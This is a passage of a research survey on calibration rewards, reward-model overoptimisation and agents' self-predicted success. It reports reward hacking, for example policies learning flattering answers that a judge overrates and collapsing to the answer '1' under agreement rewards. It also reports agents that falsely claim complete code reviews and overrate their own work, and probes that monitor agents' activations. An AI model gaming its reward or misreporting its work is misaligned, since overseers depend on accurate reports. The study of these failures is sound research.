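All these training runs were short. Ma and colleagues evaluated their maths models after about 120 training steps, Bereket and Leskovec evaluated their gene models after 180, and Fan and colleagues made two passes over 9,500 problems. Leading laboratories train far larger models for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. Longer training gives a small bias in each update more time to accumulate, but it also gives a model that learns more slowly under a calibration reward more time to catch up. An accuracy gap measured after 120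 steps could therefore grow or disappear with further training.

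## What happens when a confidence estimate is used as the reward

The calibration rewards in the last two sections compare a model's confidence with a known outcome, such as an answer key. Many tasks have no answer key, so some developers use an estimate of correctness as the reward. The estimate can come from the model in training or from a separate judge. Training then raises the estimate directly, which can happen because the answers improve or because the estimate becomes less accurate.

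### Rewarding confidence or agreement

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced Intuitor, a method that runs GRPO in the usual way but rewards *self-certainty* instead of correctness. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give the reward for a response y as

$$r(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

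Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response, πₜ is the model's probability distribution for the token at position t, and U gives every possible token the same probability. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The reward is zero when the model gives every possible next token the same probability, and it rises as the model concentrates probability on a few tokens. *Entropy minimisation* has a similar effect, because it rewards low entropy in the same distributions.

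Other methods reward agreement among a model's own answers. In *test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model samples a group of answers to each question. The algorithm treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every sample that matches it. This needs no labels, so a developer can train the model on the same questions it has to answer. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues studied nearly the same method at about the same time in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025).

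### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of maths problems, using 16 problems per step and 32 answers to each. They tested the model on separate competition problems. With each training set, accuracy peaked at roughly twice its starting level. On two of the sets, rewarding agreement worked about as well as rewarding correct answers.

The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy peaked between steps 400 and 600 and then fell, while a model trained on the true answers kept improving. The agreement reward jumped as accuracy collapsed. By step 1,200, the model was responding to every problem with incoherent text followed by the final answer "1".

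He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent this. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same problems with five different rewards, and varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of samples and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

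The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response produced very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy produced repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Rewarding self-certainty or agreement led to a slower decline.

The early gains come mostly from sharpening, described earlier, in which the model gives its most common answer more often. Suppose that on half of a set of questions, the most common answer makes up 90% of the samples and is right on 90% of the questions. On the other half, it makes up 50% of the samples and is right on 50% of the questions. Samples that give any other answer are always wrong. A single sample is then right 53% of the time, and agreement is a perfectly calibrated estimate of the probability that the most common answer is right, with an AUROC of 0.74.

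If training makes the model give its most common answer to each question in 100% of samples, a single sample is right 70% of the time. Agreement is then 100% on every question, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.30 and its AUROC falls to 0.5. Training therefore improves accuracy but makes agreement useless for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, well before the model starts giving the same answer to every question.

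An experiment by He et al. supports this account. They trained the model separately on each of 25 maths problems, rewarding low entropy. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. Training on six problems, for most of which the model preferred a wrong answer, could also correct its answers to two other problems. However, the earlier runs had already shown that this kind of training could correct those two, so the result is weak evidence of how often it would help on other problems.

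### How agreement can be complete and wrong

An agreement reward does not depend on the correct answer. A model that answers "1" to every question therefore earns the maximum reward, although it is right only when the answer is 1. Its agreement is always 100%, so anyone who used agreement as a confidence estimate would conclude that the model was certain of every answer.

The collapse has two parts. The first happens separately on each question. Suppose the most common answer has probability p, and training penalises movement away from the current policy with weight β. He and colleagues show that the best policy under this reward gives the same answer a probability of

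$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}$$

Each full round multiplies the odds of the most likely answer by e^{1/β}. If that factor is 2, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, 73% and 84% in the first three rounds, and to 99.9% after ten. Real training takes only part of this step each round, so the probability rises more slowly. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also offers a proof that the probability of the most likely answer goes to 1 whether or not it is correct.

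In the second part, one answer spreads across different questions. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a steady supply of new, hard problems makes it easier for the model to learn a single answer for everything than to settle on an answer to each. This would explain why they saw no such collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. The model's answer to nearly every problem became the same on each attempt. The reward then had little left to change, and accuracy stayed high. Training on a small test set can therefore preserve accuracy, but agreement still stops being a useful confidence estimate.

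Studies disagree about what happens to a model's reasoning when it collapses. Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model wrote nearly random text before its answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that reasoning stayed largely intact under an agreement reward, while the model put a wrong but consistent answer in the answer box. That model's performance on other tasks was similar before and after the collapse, so tests on those tasks would not have revealed it.

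### Can developers prevent the collapse?

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small labelled set. One per cent of the DAPO problems was enough to find a good stopping point.
- They took the majority answers from the starting model and kept them fixed. The policy could no longer change its own labels, and training was stable with similar accuracy.
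- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, which prevented a collapse over three passes through the data.

The first remedy uses outside information about which answers are correct. The other two can work without it, but they still reward a wrong answer whenever the starting model's majority answer is wrong.

Another approach adds a bonus for rare answers. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) calculated how much weight this bonus needs to prevent collapse in a simplified model of training on one problem. If developers add the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, its weight must exceed 1/log(G − 1), where G is the number of samples. For 16 samples, this is about 0.37. If they add the bonus after the division, the weight must be two to three times larger.

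When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on 500 unlabelled maths problems, a bonus added before the division prevented collapse. The bonus raised the chance that at least one of 32 samples was right, but lowered the accuracy of a single sample.

Preventing collapse does not necessarily preserve a useful confidence estimate. Hwang and Hwang also analysed a version in which training pulls all the answers towards equal probability. With ten possible answers and a pull of weight 0.05, their formula implies that the most likely answer ends at 95% probability whether it started at 15% or 60%. With a weight of 0.3, every answer ends at 10%. In both cases, agreement becomes the same on every question. They prove that this kind of pull never changes which answers are more likely than others, so it can keep a correct answer among the samples but cannot correct a wrong majority. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning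 Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise notes that safeguards for agreement rewards leave the reward tied to the model's own answers.

### Learned judges

A separate judge removes one source of collapse, because the policy cannot raise its scores by agreeing with itself. But the policy can still find answers that the judge overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described the typical result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). As a policy trains against a fixed reward model, the score keeps rising, while the true quality of the answers peaks and then falls.

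Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, attribute this to distribution shift. Developers train the judge on a limited set of responses, and the policy then produces responses unlike those in the set. It may learn to write longer answers or add formatting and emojis because the judge scores these features too highly.

A small calculation shows how this can produce a peak. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^{r/β}, where r is the judge's score. Suppose a model writes poor, good and flattering answers. The judge correctly scores poor answers 0.3 and good ones 0.7, but it gives flattering answers 0.9 although their true quality is 0.1. In the table, a higher 1/β means stronger optimisation.

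| 1/β | Poor | Good | Flattering | Judge's average score | True average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 5% | 84% | 11% | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0% | 42% | 58% | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 0% | 9% | 91% | 0.88 | 0.15 |

Optimisation at first mostly replaces poor answers with good ones, but later it replaces good answers with ones the judge overrates. An auditor who tested the judge on the starting model's answers would find its average score within 0.01 of the truth, because only 1% of those answers trigger its error. In the optimizer's curse with purely random errors, by contrast, stronger selection inflates the estimate but still improves the true value of the choice.

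Huang and colleagues try to keep the judge up to date by giving it the policy's internal activations and retraining a small part of it at every step. The retraining uses no new human labels and instead treats the answers that the judge scored highest and lowest as the better and worse of a pair. The method improved responses in chat and summarisation. It lets the judge adapt to the policy's new style, but it adds no new evidence about which answers are good.

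### A judge that stayed calibrated for 100 steps

A judge's calibration does not always fail quickly. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems using a judge with 26.1 billion parameters, about 15 times as many as the model being trained. The judge read each solution and estimated the probability that the final answer was correct, without seeing the answer key. They asked the judge twice, swapping the order of the options, and averaged the two probabilities.

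They then used 1,024 labelled answers from four other models to fit two numbers that convert this average into a calibrated probability. They froze the judge before training the policy. An automatic check recorded whether each of the policy's answers was right, but did not affect its reward.

Over 25,600 answers from the changing policy, the judge had an ECE of 0.074 and an AUROC of 0.956. Its average score stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so there was no sign that the policy was learning to exploit it. A second judge, which used the same model but took its scores from ordinary token probabilities, had an ECE of 0.141.

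| Reward used to train Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy on 500 maths problems |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Judge read through token probabilities | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

Some Qwen models improve under almost any reinforcement learning, which is why the comparison with a random reward matters. Here the random reward made little difference, so most of the gain came from the judge's scores.

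This is good evidence that a frozen judge can stay calibrated while a policy changes, but the optimisation pressure was modest. Training lasted 100 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight answers to each, for a total of 25,600 answers. That is little more than half of one pass through the training problems. In 57% of the groups, the eight answers were all right or all wrong, so the judge's scores gave the policy little to learn from. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment on DAPO, accuracy was still rising after roughly 200,000 answers, eight times as many as in this run. The models and rewards were different, but a run this short could easily end before a slow failure appears. Agnihotri and Kapoor also used a single random seed and only maths problems, and their company built the judge.

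The judge was less reliable on hard problems. The researchers trained another copy of the policy for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed. The judge gave the answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. Its AUROC was still 0.89, so it usually scored right answers above wrong ones. This overconfidence could arise without the policy exploiting the judge, because the researchers had fitted the two numbers on problems of mixed difficulty, and those values did not suit a set where most answers were wrong.

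Fresh labels can correct part of such an error. When Agnihotri and Kapoor refitted the two numbers on 100 labelled examples, the judge's ECE on programming answers from other models fell from 0.142 to 0.090. They suggest doing the same for hard maths problems, but have not yet tested it.

### Checking the judge during training

Developers can also check some of the policy's outputs against real results while training continues. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, did this for a policy, Qwen3.8-27B, that proposes changes to language model training. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, predicted how much each proposal would improve a small model. The judge's weights stayed fixed, but its prompt contained the results of 100 real experiments.

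The difficulty is that the policy receives only the judge's prediction. The true gain can be split into two parts:

$$\text{true gain}=\text{predicted gain}+\text{(true gain}-\text{predicted gain)}$$

Training raises the first part on average, but the second can fall by more than the first rises. To measure it, the researchers paused training after steps 16, 40 and 64, ran some of the policy's highest-rated proposals, and added the results to the judge's prompt. Adding results can change which proposals the judge prefers, which recalibration cannot do.

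By step 96, the policy had trained on about 24,600 proposals, and the researchers had run 100 of them, or 0.4%. Those runs took about 1,090 GPU-hours and cost roughly $15,500. Including the first 100 experiments and the judge's predictions, the data cost $40,100. Lin and colleagues estimate that running about as many proposals as the policy trained on, at 45 GPU-hours each, would cost over $16 million.

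Without the checks, the judge became worse than chance at picking which of two proposals for the same task had the better real result. For a policy trained with the original 100 records, its accuracy fell from 72% at step 16 to 37% at step 128. With checks, including a fourth round after step 96, accuracy at step 128 was 61%. It was 44% when the researchers scored the same proposals using only the original records, so much of the difference came from the new results themselves.

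In one case, checks corrected an error by the judge. The judge predicted that changing the number of tokens per update would help a family of small models called NanoChat, but the change made them worse. In the run without checks, the change grew from about 30% of the policy's NanoChat proposals to 79% by step 64. In the run with checks, the first round tested seven of these proposals, and five did harm. The judge then began to penalise the change, which fell to 8% of NanoChat proposals by step 64.

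It also mattered which proposals the researchers checked. On the main group of test tasks, checking highly rated proposals gave an average improvement of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte of text (a measure of prediction error), while checking the same number of randomly chosen ones gave 10.8. Adding 100 random experiments before training gave 14.8, so random checks during training were worse than starting with more data.

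A check can also mislead the judge. In the run with random checks, one change happened to improve the single model the researchers tried it on. The judge began to reward that change, which later made up 53% of the policy's proposals for a family of models, even though it made those models worse on average. The researchers ran each checked proposal only once, so a lucky or unusual result could influence thousands of later rewards.

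Even with checks on highly rated proposals, many errors remained. At steps 16, 64 and 128, 30% to 36% of the proposals that the judge scored above their group's average were really below it. Without checks, this rate rose from 18% to 55%. The two runs used the same records until step 16 and already differed by at least 12 points at that step, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

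Some errors also grow between checks. The harmful NanoChat change kept spreading for several steps after the first round of checks, and reached 45% of the policy's proposals for that family at step 24. Other errors may never be found, because Lin and colleagues check only proposals that the judge rates highly. If the judge gives a useful change a low score, nobody runs it. Training then makes the policy propose that change less often, so there are fewer chances to catch the mistake.

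## Whether agents can predict success on long tasks

Checking an agent's work against real results is expensive, so developers want agents to estimate their own chance of completing a task. An agent that expected to fail could decline the task, ask for help, or stop before spending hours on it.

### What the estimate has to predict

The quantity of interest is the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far:

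$$c_t=\Pr(Y=1\mid h_t)$$

Here Y is 1 if the finished work passes its check and 0 otherwise, and hₜ is everything the agent has seen and done up to step t. Before the first step, hₜ is only the task description. Kaddour and colleagues call this probability P(IS), for "probability that I succeed", by analogy with P(IK).

An agent's success on a long task is harder to predict than the correctness of a single answer because the agent has not yet done most of the work. It has to predict dozens of its own future actions and how a computer or website will respond to them. Small chances of error also add up. If 50 steps must all go right, a 99% chance of success at each step gives a 61% chance overall, while 98% gives only 36%. But agents often notice and fix their mistakes, so the agent must also predict how often it will recover.

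Labels are also scarce. Hathidara (2026) points out in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* that many routes can lead to success, so it is often unclear whether a single step was correct. Only the final outcome gives a clear label, so a long run produces just one.

Such estimates can be tested in two simple ways. First, the average estimate over a fixed set of tasks should stay the same as the work proceeds, because calibrated estimates average to the share of tasks that succeed, whether the agent gives them at the start, halfway or at the end. If the average drifts, the estimates were miscalibrated at some point. Second, the agent's ranking of tasks by likelihood of success should improve, or at least not get worse, because the agent can still use all the information it had earlier.

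### Predicting success before starting

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families predicted whether they could solve 1,140 short Python tasks. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't use it to solve the task before making its prediction. They also warned the models in the prompt that predicting success and then failing would be a serious mistake.

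Every model overestimated its success rate. Most ranked the tasks better than chance, but more capable models were not generally better at this. Within the Claude family, though, more capable models were less overconfident and tended to have higher AUROCs. Most Claude models still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models.

Newer models show the same bias. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models, and two small models on two benchmarks. The models were given descriptions of command-line tasks, such as configuring a server or repairing software. Each model attempted every task 32 times, which gives a good measure of its true success rate.

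| Model | Success, TBLite | Overestimate | Success, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

All three models lowered their predictions on the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell. GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21 on TBLite, slightly worse than the 0.20 it would have had by predicting 72.8% for every task. The small models did much worse than a constant forecast. On a task that involved authenticating users over a network connection, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B failed every time.

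### Deciding which tasks to accept

An overconfident agent may still make good decisions if it learns to discount its own estimates. To test this, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts, each for one Python task. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for a wrong one. It could see its earlier decisions and results, and had instructions to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

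Half the contracts used tasks that every model had solved, and half used tasks that every model had failed. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that judged perfectly would earn $0.50 per contract. This split makes the choice easier in one respect, because a model could do well by recognising which tasks are hard for all models, without knowing anything about its own abilities.

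GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour over the nine contracts, and its average profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted fewer contracts as it gained experience, reaching the ideal rate of one half by the fifth. Its profits rose, although it did not get better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. A model that accepts half the contracts and can solve 70% of those earns an average of 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = $0.20 per contract offered. If it accepted every contract, it would earn nothing on average, even with the same ability to tell them apart.

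All the models continued to predict success rates above 50%, despite repeated failures. One obstacle was that they received results only for the contracts they accepted, so they got no feedback on whether declining a contract had been right.

The researchers also asked whether the models' choices were rational given their stated estimates. For each level of earnings w, they looked for a confidence threshold that separated accepted contracts from declined ones, and such thresholds reproduced nearly all the decisions. At the threshold p, a rational agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

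$$p\,u(w+1)+(1-p)\,u(w-1)=u(w)$$

where u(w) is the value the agent places on having earned w dollars. A threshold of 70% would mean that losing a dollar mattered 2.3 times as much as gaining one. Every model was risk-averse in this sense.

The equation guarantees that u rises with earnings for any threshold between 0 and 100%, though Barkan and colleagues count this rise as further evidence of rationality. The useful finding is that stated confidence predicts the decisions so well. A high threshold could also mean that the model discounts a confidence figure that there is reason to distrust. In either case, the poor decisions came mainly from estimates that were too high.

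### Does the estimate improve as the agent works?

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually solving the task, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

Every model was overconfident throughout, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they eventually solved and then slowly caught up on tasks they eventually failed. The final AUROC was significantly higher than the first for only four of the ten models. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

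The optimizer's curse may explain some of this rise. An agent that keeps revising until its work looks right is using its own judgement to choose the final version. Suppose its self-check wrongly passes 20% of bad solutions, independently for each revision. On a task the agent cannot solve, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten revisions will pass. The agent will therefore usually finish with work it judges correct, however hard the task was. Barkan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

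Confidence can also fall without predicting success any better. Kaddour and colleagues had a second agent, built on the same model, check a coding agent's progress on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks after a quarter, half and three quarters of its steps.

| Model | True success rate | Estimate at 25% | Estimate at 50% | Estimate at 75% | AUROC at 25% | AUROC at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
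| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 0.62 | 0.52 |

Average estimates fell by 20 points or more for every model, but they fell about equally on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. Claude's fell by 46 points on its successes and 38 on its failures. A rule that stopped runs when confidence dropped would therefore have stopped many that went on to succeed. GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE improved from 0.32 to 0.19 over the same period, but only because its average estimate moved closer to the true success rate. Gemini's AUROC rose, but the sample contained only 22 Gemini successes.

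Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, studied agents that search the web to answer difficult questions. Five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters stated their confidence at every step. Halfway through, the average AUROC was at most 0.60 for stated confidence and for every measure based on token probabilities. It was still below 0.70 when 90% of the steps were complete, but the AUROC for stated confidence reached 0.85 at the last step.

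The researchers attribute the late rise to *path switching*, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. Confidence in an abandoned line is a poor predictor of whether the final answer is correct. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that need persistent searching, agents switched an average of 8.5 times per run. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 before the last switch and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. The pattern was the same for easy and hard questions.

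Intermediate confidence was more useful on command-line tasks, where three of the models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point. An agent that has changed files cannot switch direction as freely as one that has only read web pages, and the agents did switch less often on these tasks.

Even the final estimates in the web-search experiment were much too high on average. Average confidence was 77% at the halfway point and 65% at the end, but only about 31% of the runs succeeded. Final confidence was still useful for deciding when to try again, because restarting runs that ended with low confidence gave higher accuracy than interrupting runs midway, for a similar number of steps. However, restarting until confidence passes a threshold selects for overestimates, so confidence in the accepted answer will tend to be too high.

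### Judging finished work

Kaddour and colleagues also collected estimates before the coding agent started and after it finished. The reviewing agent could read the code but not run it. In another version, they prompted the reviewer to look for bugs before estimating. Some of the averages below are calculated from the published gaps between estimates and success rates.

| Model | True success rate | Estimate before | Estimate after | After looking for bugs | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
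|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For all three models, estimates made before starting ranked the tasks slightly better than estimates made after seeing the patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success before starting and identified the main risk, which was that the agent would not know an exact setting in the Chromium browser. The estimate rose to 82% after the reviewer saw a neat patch, but the patch failed.

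The evidence for this advantage is weak. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 for predictions made before starting the task and 0.46 to 0.70 for those made afterwards. Claude's intervals overlap just as much, and Gemini's difference is only 0.02. The data better support the claim that seeing the finished patch gave no clear benefit, which is surprising in itself.

Asking the models to look for bugs lowered the estimates of all three. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so the search added no information about which patches would work. Its ECE was still 0.30, compared with 0.01 after recalibrating the ordinary estimates. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on bad patches and 5 on good ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. The search may have helped these two models tell good patches from bad ones, but neither difference was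 statistically significant. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

The overconfidence does not seem to come from models favouring their own work. In a test on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. Gemini also rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches higher, giving them 91% and its own 72%. Both sets of estimates may reflect a real difference in quality.

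Finished web searches were much easier to judge than finished patches, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.51 to 0.58. One likely reason is that a searcher can compare its answer with every detail in the question, while a patch must pass tests that the reviewer never sees.

### Self-assessment in models from late 2026

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked newer agents to score their own work on ProgramBench, where an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and must rewrite the program from scratch. Each agent estimated how well it did on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared this score with the percentage of hidden tests passed. The score is therefore not a probability of complete success.

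Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by an average of 20 points, and the scores they gave themselves had little connection with how well they did on each task. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overrated itself and gave scores in the mid-90s to several runs that passed fewer than half the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points.

Opus 5's underestimates of its own scores may come from better programming ability rather than better self-knowledge. Opus 4.8 passed 65% of tests on average, so its self-scores must have averaged about 85. Opus 5 passed about 97%, and it gave itself 86 on two runs that passed 99.5% and 96.7%. A model that always gave itself about 85 would look overconfident at Opus 4.8's pass rate and underconfident at Opus 5's. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different prompts. But Opus 5 also overestimated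 itself on the hardest case, a rewrite of the PHP language, where it and GPT-5.6 Sol both gave themselves about 70 when their true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

The agents' forecasts of their own running time also varied little between tasks. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted roughly an hour and a half for most tasks. Opus 4.8 happened to take 85 minutes on average, which made its forecasts look accurate, while GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes. The study's main experiments used the later GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but measured control and awareness of time rather than self-assessed success.

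Agents' final reports can also be wrong about simpler facts than quality, such as whether the agent read every file. *AgentTime* asked for a score, whereas *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examined what agents volunteered after a code review. Twelve models, eight of them proprietary frontier models, had to read every file they were given but failed to in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything.

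### A hard task or a failing attempt?

A predictor can get a high AUROC by separating hard tasks from easy ones, even if it has no information about how the current attempt is going. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two software tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task a 90% chance of success and every attempt at the second a 10% chance has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives every attempt the same score.

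Over a whole benchmark, the AUROC is a weighted average:

$$A=w\,A_{\text{within}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{between}}$$

In the datasets the researchers examined, less than 0.07% of success–failure pairs consisted of two attempts by the same model at the same task. The usual AUROC therefore depends almost entirely on comparisons between different tasks or models. A predictor using only each model's success rate on each task reached an AUROC of up to 0.945.

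Among attempts by the same model at the same task, early predictions of success had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.55. This was true of published monitoring systems, probes on internal activations and predictors based on the agent's actions. Predictions were better later in the run and for weaker agents.

Knowing that a task is hard helps a developer decide whether to attempt it and how much computing to use. But stopping an attempt and starting again makes sense only if the current attempt looks less likely to succeed than a new one. In simulations with a fixed budget, stopping early helped only when the AUROC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

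### Training agents on final outcomes

Most of these studies used agents that had not been specifically trained to predict success. Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B to do so in text-based environments. At every step, the agent chose an action and stated the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. After the attempt ended, the agent received a reward based on the Brier score of each estimate, measured against the attempt's outcome.

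Hathidara first trained the agent on recorded attempts. Its AUROC rose from 0.462 to 0.850 in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and rose to 0.681 and 0.722 in two text games, ALFWorld and TextWorld. However, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.799 in WebShop, 0.787 in ALFWorld and 0.855 in TextWorld, beating the trained agent in both games. Failed attempts tend to run for longer, so a late step is a sign of failure. After Hathidara removed the effects of step number and length, the trained agent's AUROC was still between 0.626 and 0.811, while the untrained agent's was close to 0.5.

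A second experiment trained the agent as it played ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. The agent attempted each task six times, and the update rule compared each attempt's outcome and confidence reward with the group averages. The rule did not divide by the standard deviation, which avoided the distortion Bereket and Leskovec found in GRPO. Hathidara tried four versions of the confidence reward.

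| ALFWorld, tasks kept out of training | Untrained agent | Four trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 20.1% | 18.9% to 20.3% |
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.053 to 0.115 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044 to 0.054 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| AUROC, first three steps, attempts at the same task | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 |

Training greatly improved calibration and did not noticeably reduce success. Much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so an agent that always reported 5.7% would have had a Brier score of 0.054, about as good as the trained agents'. The rise in AUROC over the first three steps is better evidence that the agents learned more than how rare success was. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose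 from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

The agents mostly learned which tasks they would fail, and they recognised these tasks from the first step. They did not clearly improve at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task, although that comparison used only 7 to 13 tasks. The training method helps explain this. When all six attempts at a task fail, the reward lowers confidence at every step of every attempt, which teaches the agent that the task is hard. The agent can learn to tell attempts apart only from tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail.

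In a further experiment, Hathidara trained the agent again in TextWorld. Hathidara describes this as transfer, but it shows only that the method can work in a second environment, not that an agent can carry the skill from one environment to another. There, the AUROC for attempts at the same task rose by 0.070 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the whole attempt. In live WebShop training, too few attempts succeeded for a clear result.

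### Reading success from internal activations

Researchers can use probes to look for signs of failure that an agent does not report. Mammen and colleagues tested three open coding models on Bash, SQL and Python tasks. Their main probe averages the model's activations at the end of each action and predicts whether the task will succeed. A second probe measures how much the activations change between steps. In each of the nine combinations of model and language, one of the two probes had the highest AUROC, between 0.70 and 0.84. The AUROC for token confidence ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. Each model attempted each task only once, so the results do not show whether these methods detect failing attempts or just hard tasks.

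Probes can also track an agent's progress during a task. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, recorded 22,714 runs by two medium-sized open models on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. They ran the tests after each edit and trained probes to predict the results from the model's activations. The probes detected whether the current code was fully correct with an AUROC of up to 0.83, and predicted the state of the code up to about 25 steps ahead better than chance.

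Silva and colleagues tested the probes on new tasks, and report that probes trained on one benchmark also worked on the other without retraining. This is stronger evidence of transfer than Hathidara's, though both benchmarks consist of software repairs. Predictions of whether code will be correct 25 steps ahead may also rely partly on task difficulty, since a model working on an easy task will probably have correct code later. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested probes on runs from the same dataset, and those probes were among the early predictors that did little better than chance within a task.

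Some results with small models look more promising for stopping failing runs early. In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), probes predicted failure in TextCraft, a crafting game, with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 after a single round. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, AUROC rose from 0.591 in the first round to 0.896 in the third. But these figures pool all episodes still running, so they too may largely reflect which tasks are hard.

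*Claim Laundering* (2026) gives models a record in which every task is described as successful, whether or not it was, so a predictor cannot do well by detecting optimistic language. In simulated phone tasks, probes had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.79, 0.16 to 0.24 higher than the models' own output scores. In WebShop, the probes separated success from failure perfectly, while the output scores had AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.65. The evaluation used apps, tasks or goals that the probes had not seen in training.

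These probes detect whether a task has already failed, which is easier than predicting whether it will. Still, the models' output scores did not reflect much of the evidence in their activations. The study recommends training a detector on labelled examples from the agent it will monitor, because mismatched synthetic examples are a poor substitute.

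## What feedback can guarantee and self-examination cannot

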